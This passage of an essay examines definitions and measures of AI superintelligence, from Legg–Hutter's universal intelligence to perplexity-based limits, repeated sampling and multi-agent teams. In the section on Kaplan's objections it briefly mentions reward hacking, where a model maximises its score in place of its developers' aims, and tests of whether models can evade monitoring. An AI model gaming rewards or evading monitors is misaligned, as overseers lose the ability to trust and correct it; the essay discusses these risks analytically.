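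Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", since the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. He was right about the example. Pinker's remark also seems to conflict with his own position, because if some minds search the space of theories better than others, a mind's quality seems to be a matter of degree. Pinker could answer that every science needs its own kind of good search. The disagreement would then be about how much a talent for one field helps in another.

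### A statistic about people

Psychologists have found that people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well at recalling digits and solving visual puzzles. A single number, known as g or general intelligence, summarises much of this pattern. Pinker has long defended g, and the blogger Sarah Constantin asked why it couldn't extend beyond the highest human scores.

He answered in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* that g describes differences among humans within the narrow range they occupy. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines often have good suspension too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could build a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. Computers have also excelled at parts of IQ tests since the 1970s. A few lines of code can recall far longer strings of digits than any person, but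 that ability has never helped anyone cure cancer.

Pinker is right that abilities that are correlated among people may not be correlated among machines. Human brains share a basic design, so something that improves one part, such as good nutrition in childhood, may well improve the rest. A calculator only does arithmetic, so improving it doesn't improve any other ability. The abilities of some machines may still rise together, and researchers can check this by testing many systems on many tasks.

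Pinker also compared "superintelligence" with "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision, great strength and near-invulnerability, and would recognise Superman on meeting him. But no single advanced physiology produces all these abilities, and nobody will gain them by taking more steroids. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that see through flesh, using a different technology for each.

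Aaronson replied that Pinker had confused whether superintelligence is a coherent idea with whether it is possible. By a "coherent" idea, Aaronson meant one whose instances we could recognise. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense but physically impossible, while a square circle isn't even coherent. If Pinker agreed that we would recognise a superintelligence, the remaining question was whether physics and engineering allow one. Aaronson suggested a test that went beyond speed and memory, which was whether a mind was as far above von Neumann in understanding as von Neumann was above an average person. He saw no reason to think that evolution had brought the human brain near the physical limit.

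He added that a sceptic in the nineteenth century might have laughed at one device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a diary and doing difficult sums, since these abilities have so little in common. One device does them all because they are all computation. Pinker answered with the example of the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s but which never arrived because it would have been difficult to build and barely worth having.

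So far, the comparison with the computer has held up better. *From AGI to ASI* lists recent work by AI systems, including translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. General models trained largely on text now do such work, along with a good deal of mathematics, and nobody had to invent a separate gadget for each job. But none of these tasks requires a body, and a machine can check its own answers to many of them, so Pinker's doubts about other kinds of work could still prove right.

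### Ladders and vans

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected to the idea of a single scale of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium. People often picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, humans higher up and AI climbing past us. Kelly compared this to the old picture of evolution as a ladder, which ignores that today's bacteria have been evolving for as long as we have. He doubted that anybody could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which most people could not do.

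Kelly expected artificial minds to differ from ours in many directions. His list of 26 possible kinds includes a faster version of a human mind, a slow mind with an enormous memory, and a global mind made of millions of dim ones. Bostrom's speed and collective superintelligence are therefore two entries among many. Several other entries are minds that can create "a greater mind", a phrase that is hard to understand if no mind is greater than another.

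One mind can exceed another even if intelligence has many dimensions. Suppose we score three abilities out of ten, and a person gets 5, 5 and 5. Machine A gets 9, 9 and 2, so whether it is smarter than the person depends on how we weight the abilities. Machine B gets 8, 7 and 6, so it is smarter than the person whatever weights we choose. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, so it describes a machine like B and doesn't need a total score. Kelly's argument is a good one against ranking squirrels and octopuses, or machines A and B, but not against Bostrom's definition.

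He also thought that a machine like B was unlikely, because engineers have to make trade-offs and specialised tools always outperform general-purpose ones. But the human mind is a general-purpose tool too. A van is slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, but it is faster than a bicycle and carries more, because it uses far more energy. Similarly, an AI can draw on a whole data centre, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. The van still can't get down a narrow alley, but the word "virtually" allows for exceptions like that.

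### Three meanings in one book

James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) argues that Bostrom's book uses "intelligence" in three senses and switches between them to suit its argument. The first is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do. The second is a single measurable quantity, rather like IQ. The third is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end.

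Fodor matched these senses with the steps of Bostrom's argument. Intelligence has to be one quantity for a machine's intelligence to grow faster the more of it there is, since an equation for its growth needs a variable. The machine needs the full range of human abilities to become good at hacking, persuasion and scientific research. Fodor found it plausible that a machine would devote itself to something absurd, such as making paperclips, only if its intelligence were narrow skill at planning, because he thought a machine that could also ponder moral dilemmas and interpret poetry would question such a goal. He concluded that no single sense makes all the steps likely.

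A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once, and the mathematics supports this. Suppose better programming speeds up chip design and better chips speed up programming. If each ability grows in proportion to the level of the other, both grow exponentially, although neither is "intelligence". Growth would slow only if progress also depended on a third ability that the other two didn't improve. Fodor's objection is therefore a reason to ask which abilities AI research needs, but it doesn't rule out rapid growth. It doesn't affect a speed explosion, because Chalmers's version has an obvious quantity to measure, the speed of the computers.

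The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), prefer to discuss power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically much like their ancestors before modern technology, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to knowledge and tools, and they count AI among the tools. On this view, an AI should be compared with a person or team equipped with good software.

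Their approach emphasizes what a system can do, which is what most people care about. But it doesn't supply a single quantity to exceed, because a general, a banker and a popular singer have different kinds of power. A system's abilities also still affect how much power it can get.

### An average over every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply a single quantity in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg went on to co-found DeepMind. They defined intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is very close to Pinker's definition. Where Pinker saw a separate intelligence for each goal and environment, Legg and Hutter took an average over all of them:

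Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. The sum covers every such environment that a computer could simulate.

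There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment μ, and each extra digit halves the weight. Simple environments therefore count most. Legg and Hutter justified this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 and consider that the intelligent answer, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

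Suppose one game takes 3 binary digits to describe and another takes 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets the full reward in the complicated game and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A learner that gets half the reward in the simple game and nothing in the other scores 0.0625, 64 times as much. By similar reasoning, Legg and Hutter ranked the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward.

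The formula has no term for time. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as the agent needs, so an agent that answers in a second gets the same score as one that gives the same answers after a century. Legg and Hutter considered adding a limit on computing resources and decided that it would be "either superfluous, or wrong". They pointed out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Their score does reward an agent for learning from few observations, however long each turn takes.

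A copy of someone's mind running a million times faster would therefore have the same score as the original. A company would count as one agent. Hiring more staff would raise its score only if they improved its decisions, and finishing the work sooner would not change it. Because the measure leaves out speed and the number of minds, it captures something like quality alone.

It also gives a precise scale for the differences that Aaronson's 2008 argument leaves open, since Turing-universal minds can have very different scores.

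Nobody can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that turning the measure into a practical test was not straightforward. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

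Sceptics can fairly say that their objection still applies to an average, because someone must decide how much each task counts, and different weights can give different rankings. Legg and Hutter even wondered whether people would score much better than some learning algorithms on their measure, since human brains are specialised to process sensory input. A measure on which humans did badly would be of little use for deciding when a machine had become superhuman.

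Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which uses their score as theoretical support without trying to calculate it. The paper suggests that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could consider only tasks of current or future human interest, but somebody would then have to decide which tasks those are. The paper's description of superintelligence adds speed as a separate requirement because the score doesn't account for it.

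### Does a faster mind think better?

Hutter returned to the subject of speed in 2012 and asked what happens when a mind, its surroundings, or both speed up. If both speed up equally, as in a simulated world on a faster computer, the inhabitants notice nothing. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each thing it observes, and its decisions should improve. He suspected a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

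Whether faster thinking makes a better chess player depends on the time limit. With ten seconds for each move, a player who thinks a thousand times faster has the equivalent of nearly three hours and will choose better moves. In a postal game with no deadline, the same player could think each move through as before and post it sooner. The Legg–Hutter score treats every task like the postal game, as if it had no deadline. Most real tasks fall between these two cases, so a speed superintelligence would often look like a better thinker to the people around it.

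Extra thinking time also helps good players less. Noughts and crosses has a strategy that never loses, and two players who both know it can differ only in speed. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every possible continuation would take more computing than is practically possible. Hutter noted that if intelligence in general has an upper limit and people are close to it, we could record a faster mind and follow it in slow motion, much as Aaronson had claimed. He thought we were probably far below the limit, but he couldn't rule out that we were close to it. He observed that dogs differ from worms, and people from dogs, in more than speed.

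The Legg–Hutter scale does have a limit, the score of an ideal agent called AIXI that no computer can fully run. Hutter used this to show how much talk of an "explosion" depends on the choice of scale. If the maximum is 1, a program that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 raises its score by a tenth. But if we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, the same program goes from 10 to 100, and its score grows without limit as it approaches the maximum on the original scale. Both scales rank every program in the same order. So even if people agreed on which of two minds was more intelligent, "ten times as intelligent" would have no fixed meaning, while "ten times as fast" does.

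### Predicting the next word

The question became practical in November 2026, when OpenAI proposed a number for the industry to use to limit AI. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To test it, they show it text that it didn't see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and a lower loss means better predictions. For example, if a model gave the correct tokens in a two-token text probabilities of 50% and 25%, its loss would be about 1.04, using natural logarithms.

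On OpenAI's own code, which the company uses as its main test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics in 2026 had a loss of about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Nobody could have guessed from these figures what the models would be able to do. Pachocki accepted this, and regarded the new abilities as emerging unpredictably from progress on one number. He expected more surprises at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

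He proposed that developers agree on a limit that includes perplexity, and commit not to exceed it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted evolving limits on how smart a superintelligence becomes "relative to people", and called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". Four years earlier, Pinker had said that asking for the IQ of GPT-3 made no sense.

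Some of the difficulties are technical. Models divide text into tokens differently, which alone can change the loss. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 25%, but one treats it as a single token and the other as two tokens with a probability of 50% each. The loss per token is 1.39 for the first and 0.69 for the second, although their predictions are equally good. Pachocki acknowledged that companies use different test and training data, which makes comparison hard. He added that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because every text is partly unpredictable. As models approach that floor, he expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability, so equal improvements in loss would not always bring equal gains.

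### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well.

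*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, gave some of his figures. The figures compare the loss of several OpenAI models with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of a capabilities index. The research institute Epoch AI devised the original index to combine many tests of AI ability in one scale.

| Model | Loss | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
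| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, yet their scores on the index span 22 points. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found the same pattern over a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and he concluded that nearly all of the company's progress then came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was partly an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thought possible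 but unlikely.

Kaplan also worried that a limit might lead companies to find ways to keep the number high without making their models less capable. They might also rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers wanted. He preferred to combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

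### What the yardsticks would miss

Perplexity, like the Legg–Hutter score, does not measure speed or the number of instances. Running a model on chips ten times as fast does not change its predictions, so its perplexity stays the same. A million instances of the model also have the same perplexity as one. A limit on perplexity would therefore not restrict how fast a model runs or how many instances of it run.

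Loss would measure only part of quality, because it depends on what a model can predict immediately from the text so far, not on what it can work out. The o1 model did better than GPT-4o by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, much as a person does with pencil and paper. This supports the idea that some apparent gains in quality come from extra serial work. But o1 had also learned to use those steps well through reinforcement learning, so the difference between the models was not only extra time.

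A capabilities index does register such gains, since it scores finished models' answers. It would register speed only if the tests had time limits, and the benefit of running many instances only if they could work on a test together. Like g, it summarises differences within one group, in this case AI models, so Pinker's doubts about extrapolation apply to it too. It is still better evidence than g that machine abilities can rise together, because it is based on machines' scores.

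Perplexity gives no direct way to compare a model with a person, even though Altman and Brockman wanted limits relative to people. Pachocki's post gives figures for models but none for humans. A human score might not help much, because a programmer who was worse than GPT-4 at predicting the next token could still write a better program.

*From AGI to ASI* estimates that better chips and more efficient software cut the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least four times a year. If developers kept to one perplexity limit for three years and did nothing else to improve their models, the same budget would pay for at least 64 times as many instances. OpenAI's proposals call for other measurements alongside perplexity, and a company could get the number of instances and their speed from its own records.

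## How far speed and numbers replace quality

Suppose a company keeps the same perplexity limit for three years and spends its savings on running 64 times as many instances. What those instances can do depends on how far more thinking of the same quality can replace better thinking. Vinge had to reason about this through a thought experiment about a dog, and Yudkowsky through one about chimpanzees. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace suggested a project to work out which problems suit a speed superintelligence better than a collective one, and the reverse. Developers can now investigate some of this by experiment, letting a model think for longer, running more instances of it or training it further, and then comparing the results.

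### Waiting, serial work and parallel work

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. Engineers now call this Amdahl's law, and it applies to minds as well as processors. Say a project needs W days of waiting on the outside world, S days of serial thinking and P days of parallel thinking. Then *n* minds, each *v* times as fast as a person, finish in

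W + S/v + P/(v × n) days.

A research project might occupy one person for 100 days, with 20 days of waiting for experiments, 30 of serial thinking and 50 of parallel thinking. A mind 100 times as fast would do the 80 days of thinking in 0.8 days and finish the project in 20.8 days, about 4.8 times as fast as the person. A hundred ordinary minds can shorten only the parallel thinking, so they would finish in 50.5 days, about twice as fast as one person.

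Because this project includes waiting, there is a limit to how much extra speed can shorten it, just as there is for extra minds. No matter how fast it is, one mind can't finish in less than a fifth of the person's time. A hundred minds, each a hundred times as fast as the person, take 20.3 days, only slightly less than one of them alone.

Better judgement could shorten the 20 days. A scientist who thought 100 times as fast and also chose experiments well enough to need only half as many would finish the project in 10.8 days. Some of that judgement may come from speed, because the fast mind has 2,000 subjective days to plan its experiments while it waits for them. Whether this planning would lead to better choices is an open question that depends on how much it can work out from the results it already has.

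Amdahl's law overestimates how much faster a hundred minds would finish a task than one, because it leaves out the time they would spend coordinating and assumes that an ordinary mind can do every step.

### Trying again and again

The simplest way to use many instances is to give them all the same problem and hope that one of them solves it. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

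1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance that one try succeeds | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, more tries can make up for lower quality. A system that is ten times as likely to succeed at each try needs a tenth as many tries. In the last row, no number of tries is enough.

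*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many more problems language models solve when they get many tries at each one. The models had up to 10,000 tries at each mathematics or programming problem. On a set of real faults in published software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one try each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one try. On problems from programming contests, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one try to 7.1% with 10,000.

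Extra tries could also cost less than using a better model. Five tries with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the software faults for $10.80. One try with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

Brown and colleagues also found the result in the last row of the table. When they ran eight Pythia models on the programming-contest problems, none solved a single one in 10,000 tries. They thought this was probably because the Pythia models had seen less computer code in training. On mathematics problems, one of the smallest Pythia models went from 0.27% with one try to 57% with 10,000.

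That 57% may overstate the model's ability. The researchers counted a mathematics answer as correct if its final result was right, and someone who guesses a number 10,000 times will often get it right. When they read 105 correct solutions by a stronger model to easier problems, the reasoning was sound in more than 90% of them. They did not check the small Pythia model's reasoning this way, and some of its successes were probably luck. A contest program is much harder to guess, since it has to give the right output for many different inputs.

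### Recognising a right answer

A thousand tries are useful only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. For a computer program, that can mean running tests. For a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, a checking program verifies every step. Many other kinds of work have no such check.

Extra tries help much less when no automatic checker can pick out the right answers. On mathematics problems with no such checker, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 tries per problem and to 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then had to choose one answer to each problem without knowing which was right, so they tried taking the most common answer and using a second AI model to score the answers. With the method that gained most from the extra tries, the share of problems solved rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Taking the most common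 answer fails on hard problems because a mistake can be more common than the right answer. For example, the right answer might turn up once in a thousand tries and one mistake 300 times.

An imperfect checker is also less reliable when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, and a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts one wrong answer in 1,000. About half of the answers it accepts are then wrong. If the model succeeds only once in a million tries, the checker accepts about 1,000 wrong answers for every right one. Harder problems therefore need more accurate checkers. Even software tests are far from perfect. In the set of software faults, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different verdicts on the same solution. In the contest problems, the tests rejected at least one known correct solution to 35 of the 122 problems examined.

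*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model. When the judge is good and the task is easy enough, using extra computing to generate more candidate answers works better than using it for more training, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

These results fit Bostrom's guess about quality superintelligence, for which he reserved problems whose parts depend on one another and offer no intermediate results to check. Large numbers of tries do badly on these problems because nobody can pick out the good try. His other candidates, such as strategy and philosophy, are also fields in which people still argue about which answers were right. Checking answers is part of the difficulty, along with thinking of them, so a reliable way to check answers in one of these fields would make large numbers of tries much more useful there, even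 if no model had better ideas.

### Why the last problems are so expensive

On any one problem, each new try shrinks the chance that every try has failed by a constant factor, so that chance should soon become tiny. But across whole sets of problems, researchers kept finding that success rose much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained why.

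A model might solve one problem on a test in 10% of tries and another in 0.01%. After 50 tries it has almost certainly solved the first, but it has only a 0.5% chance of having solved the second. Even after 10,000 tries, that chance is only 63%. Once the easy problems are solved, further gains in the average success rate depend on the very hard ones.

The benefit of more tries therefore depends on how many problems are nearly impossible for the model. If success chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after *k* tries would be 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after 10 tries and 1% after 100. Real tests have many more problems with chances close to zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the number of problems with very small success chances follows a power law, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−α), where α is smaller when there are more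 nearly impossible problems. With α = 0.3, ten times as many tries cut the unsolved share in half, and a thousand times as many cut it to an eighth. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the rule also works in reverse, so a slow power-law decline in the unsolved share is a sign that the test has many nearly impossible problems. They confirmed both parts of the explanation in the Pythia models' answers to 128 mathematics problems.

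Brown and colleagues point out that a model which gives every possible text some probability, however small, would eventually write every correct answer, so *p* is never exactly zero. Ten thousand failures in a row show only that *p* is probably below 0.03%. But if *p* is one in a hundred billion billion, nobody will ever see a successful try, and *p* is zero for practical purposes. When people say a model lacks an ability, its chance of success may often be this small rather than zero.

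### Training against search

Extra training makes a model better at each try, so it is the closest thing to quality that a developer can add in measured amounts. The match is imperfect because training is itself a quantity of computing. Someone who believes that quality is only speed and memory could say that the thinking just happened earlier, during training. Still, if running a model for longer could always replace training it further, that would be good evidence for their view.

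*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave an early and unusually clean measurement of how training can replace search. It studied Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 programs on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, a method related to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero combines a neural network that suggests promising moves with a search that looks ahead through their consequences. Jones varied the computing spent on training and the number of positions, from 1 to 512, that a program searched before each move. For every tenfold increase in training, a program could search about one-fifteenth as many positions and play equally well, until it was searching only one.

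Jones had thought of computing during a game as much cheaper than during training, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. Jones later thought the important difference was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position.

In Jones's study of Hex, a program with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two games in three. The odds are the same in a much simpler game, where each player draws one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins. A player who draws 200 numbers is twice as likely to have the highest as one who draws 100. Jones wondered whether Hex might work similarly, with each program having a "pool" of strategies in proportion to its computing and the better pick winning. Skill at Hex, which looks like a matter of quality, would then be a matter of numbers.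 Jones also saw no sudden jump in strength that might mark the discovery of some key idea. But Jones admitted that the match between the two games could be a coincidence, and Hex has very simple rules.

For language models the rates are similar but less consistent. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, reviews earlier work, including Jones's, and estimates that using ten times as much computing to answer often improves results as much as using 3 to 10 times as much in the first stage of training.

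*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer measurement. On a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations reached a given score with 111,300 tokens of output, while models trained with a tenth as much computing needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The post gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but its token counts support the lower figure. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computing, since a larger model uses more for each one. If model size grows with the square root of training computing, as a common rule suggests, the better-trained models would use about three times as much computing per token, and the others would need only four or five times as much computing in total to match them.

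That is a fairly good rate of exchange, but it holds only up to a point. In the same data, scores stopped rising after some number of tokens, and the better-trained models scored higher at every budget. The models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides training, so a pair that OpenAI released on the same day makes a cleaner comparison. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, had about nine times as much training as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, another test, the smaller model gained more per token. The larger model generally made better use of extra thinking on the harder tests. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model did well on the easier ones because they were already within its abilities.

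The SciCode results suggest that extra thinking and training work together, and that a better model gains more from the same amount of thinking. If thinking could fully replace training, the weaker model would gain most on hard problems, since it has the most to make up. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect with repeated tries. It tested Pythia models, whose training compute varied by a factor of about 100,000, on school mathematics problems. Extra training improved the results faster when the models had more tries at each problem.

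### Spending one budget on both

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to find the best way to divide a computing budget between training a model and using it to answer questions. The computation needed for an answer rises in proportion to the model's size, so a model half as large can make twice as many tries on the same budget. They fitted their formulas to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Developers commonly use about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, but Roberts and colleagues found that if a model is going to make many tries, it is much better to train a smaller model on far more text per parameter. Some models they then trained this way did better than conventional ones on the same budget.

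This supports the case for numbers, but the models were tiny by current standards and the problems were simple enough for them. The scoring also counted a problem as solved if any try was right, which assumes a perfect checker.

Their two formulas are interesting for another reason. In one, the average error on a task is

E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

where N is the size of the model, D the amount of training text and k the number of tries. The other letters are constants that they fitted to the data. As k grows, only the last term shrinks, and the error that comes from a small or badly trained model remains. The other formula gives each problem its own chance of success. None of these chances is exactly zero, though many can be extremely small, so the predicted share of solved problems keeps rising towards 100% as the tries increase. One formula therefore implies that numbers can never fully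 replace quality, and the other implies that in principle they can. Yet both gave nearly the same advice over the range that the researchers studied. Measurements at budgets anyone can afford may never settle the question of principle on which Deutsch and his critics disagree.

### One agent against a team

The crudest way to use a group is to have each member try the task independently. The group can also divide the task and discuss it. Evidence from human groups is mixed on how well this works, partly because researchers can't give a group and an individual exactly the same abilities and amount of thought. They can do this with AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as a web browser.

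*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised team, a lead agent handed out work and checked it. In the decentralised team, the agents debated as equals. The hybrid team had a leader but also allowed some direct discussion between agents. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so the only difference was how the agents used it. A later version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, team and test.

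| Test | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The best team in financial analysis raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. On average, though, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent in relative terms.

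The results depended heavily on whether the work could be divided among agents. In financial analysis, a single agent searched one source after another and ran out of budget before it had covered enough of them. A team could assign regulatory news to one agent, the company's filings to another and its operations to a third, then combine their findings. In *Minecraft*, a video game about building with blocks, each step of a plan depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the stock of materials, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and messages between the agents used up the budget.

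Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less to gain and messages take as much effort as before. The single agent scored 57% in *Minecraft* and 35% in financial analysis, so the difference in team results could have come from how easy the tasks were. But a single agent also scored 52% at fixing software, and teams did only 2% to 15% worse there. Serial work is the best explanation for the much larger losses in *Minecraft*. Six tests are too few to separate the two causes with much confidence, though, and of the two, only the effect of a high starting score survived the researchers' strictest statistical checks.

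Communication takes up more resources as teams grow. A single agent took about 7 turns on average to finish a task, the decentralised team 26 and the hybrid team 44. A fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. With the same total budget, agents in teams of more than three or four had too little left for their own reasoning. In a separate experiment with teams of up to nine, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited less from the larger teams.

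The equal budget makes the comparison fair, but it also means the experiment tests organisation more than numbers. Running a hundred copies of a model normally takes about a hundred times as much computing as running one. A team with that much computing could hold long discussions and still leave each member time to think. The experiment measured success, not completion time, so it doesn't show how much time a team might save. The average budget was also only about 4,800 tokens per task, far less than agents use on long projects in late 2026.

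The experiment provides some evidence on whether a team needs variety. It included 13 teams that mixed different models on the web research test. The centralised ones scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the strongest model, while the decentralised ones scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member. So mixing strong and weak models was a poor substitute for using only strong ones. The experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of equally strong models that think differently would do better.

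Kim and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to language. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one memory, but a team has to compress that information into messages, which loses details. Copies of a model might avoid this by passing their internal states to one another directly, much as Bostrom imagined copies pooling their memories. None of the teams in the experiment could do this.

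*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, found a similar pattern in larger groups. Its title refers to a 1975 book by the software manager Fred Brooks, who observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that the number of pairs who may need to coordinate grows faster than the number of people. Eight workers can form 28 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950. In the study, tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose, while total use kept climbing. These figures measure token use, not the quality of the finished application, so a larger team might still be worth using if the work is urgent. According to the paper, the result also depends on how the agents interact.

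### What the exchange costs

The amount of compute a developer can shift between training a model and running it depends on the method. Epoch AI's 2023 paper *Trading off compute in training and inference* compares several. Pruning, which removes the less useful parts of a trained model, can shift about a factor of ten. Tree search of the kind AlphaZero uses can shift a factor of about 40 each way, but this range shrinks sharply as the program approaches perfect play. Repeated tries, with a checker that takes little compute, can cut training compute by up to a factor of 1,000 if the developer uses 1,000,000 times as much to run the model. At that rate, each tenfold saving in training requires a hundred times as many tries.

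Making a hundred tries at each problem for a tenfold saving on training is a bad bargain for most purposes, because developers pay for training once but pay for tries on every problem. If better training cost an extra $1 billion and saved $100 a problem, it would be worth it for anyone with more than 10 million problems to solve. For one very valuable problem, such as designing a new drug, spending the money on tries would make more sense, provided somebody could check them.

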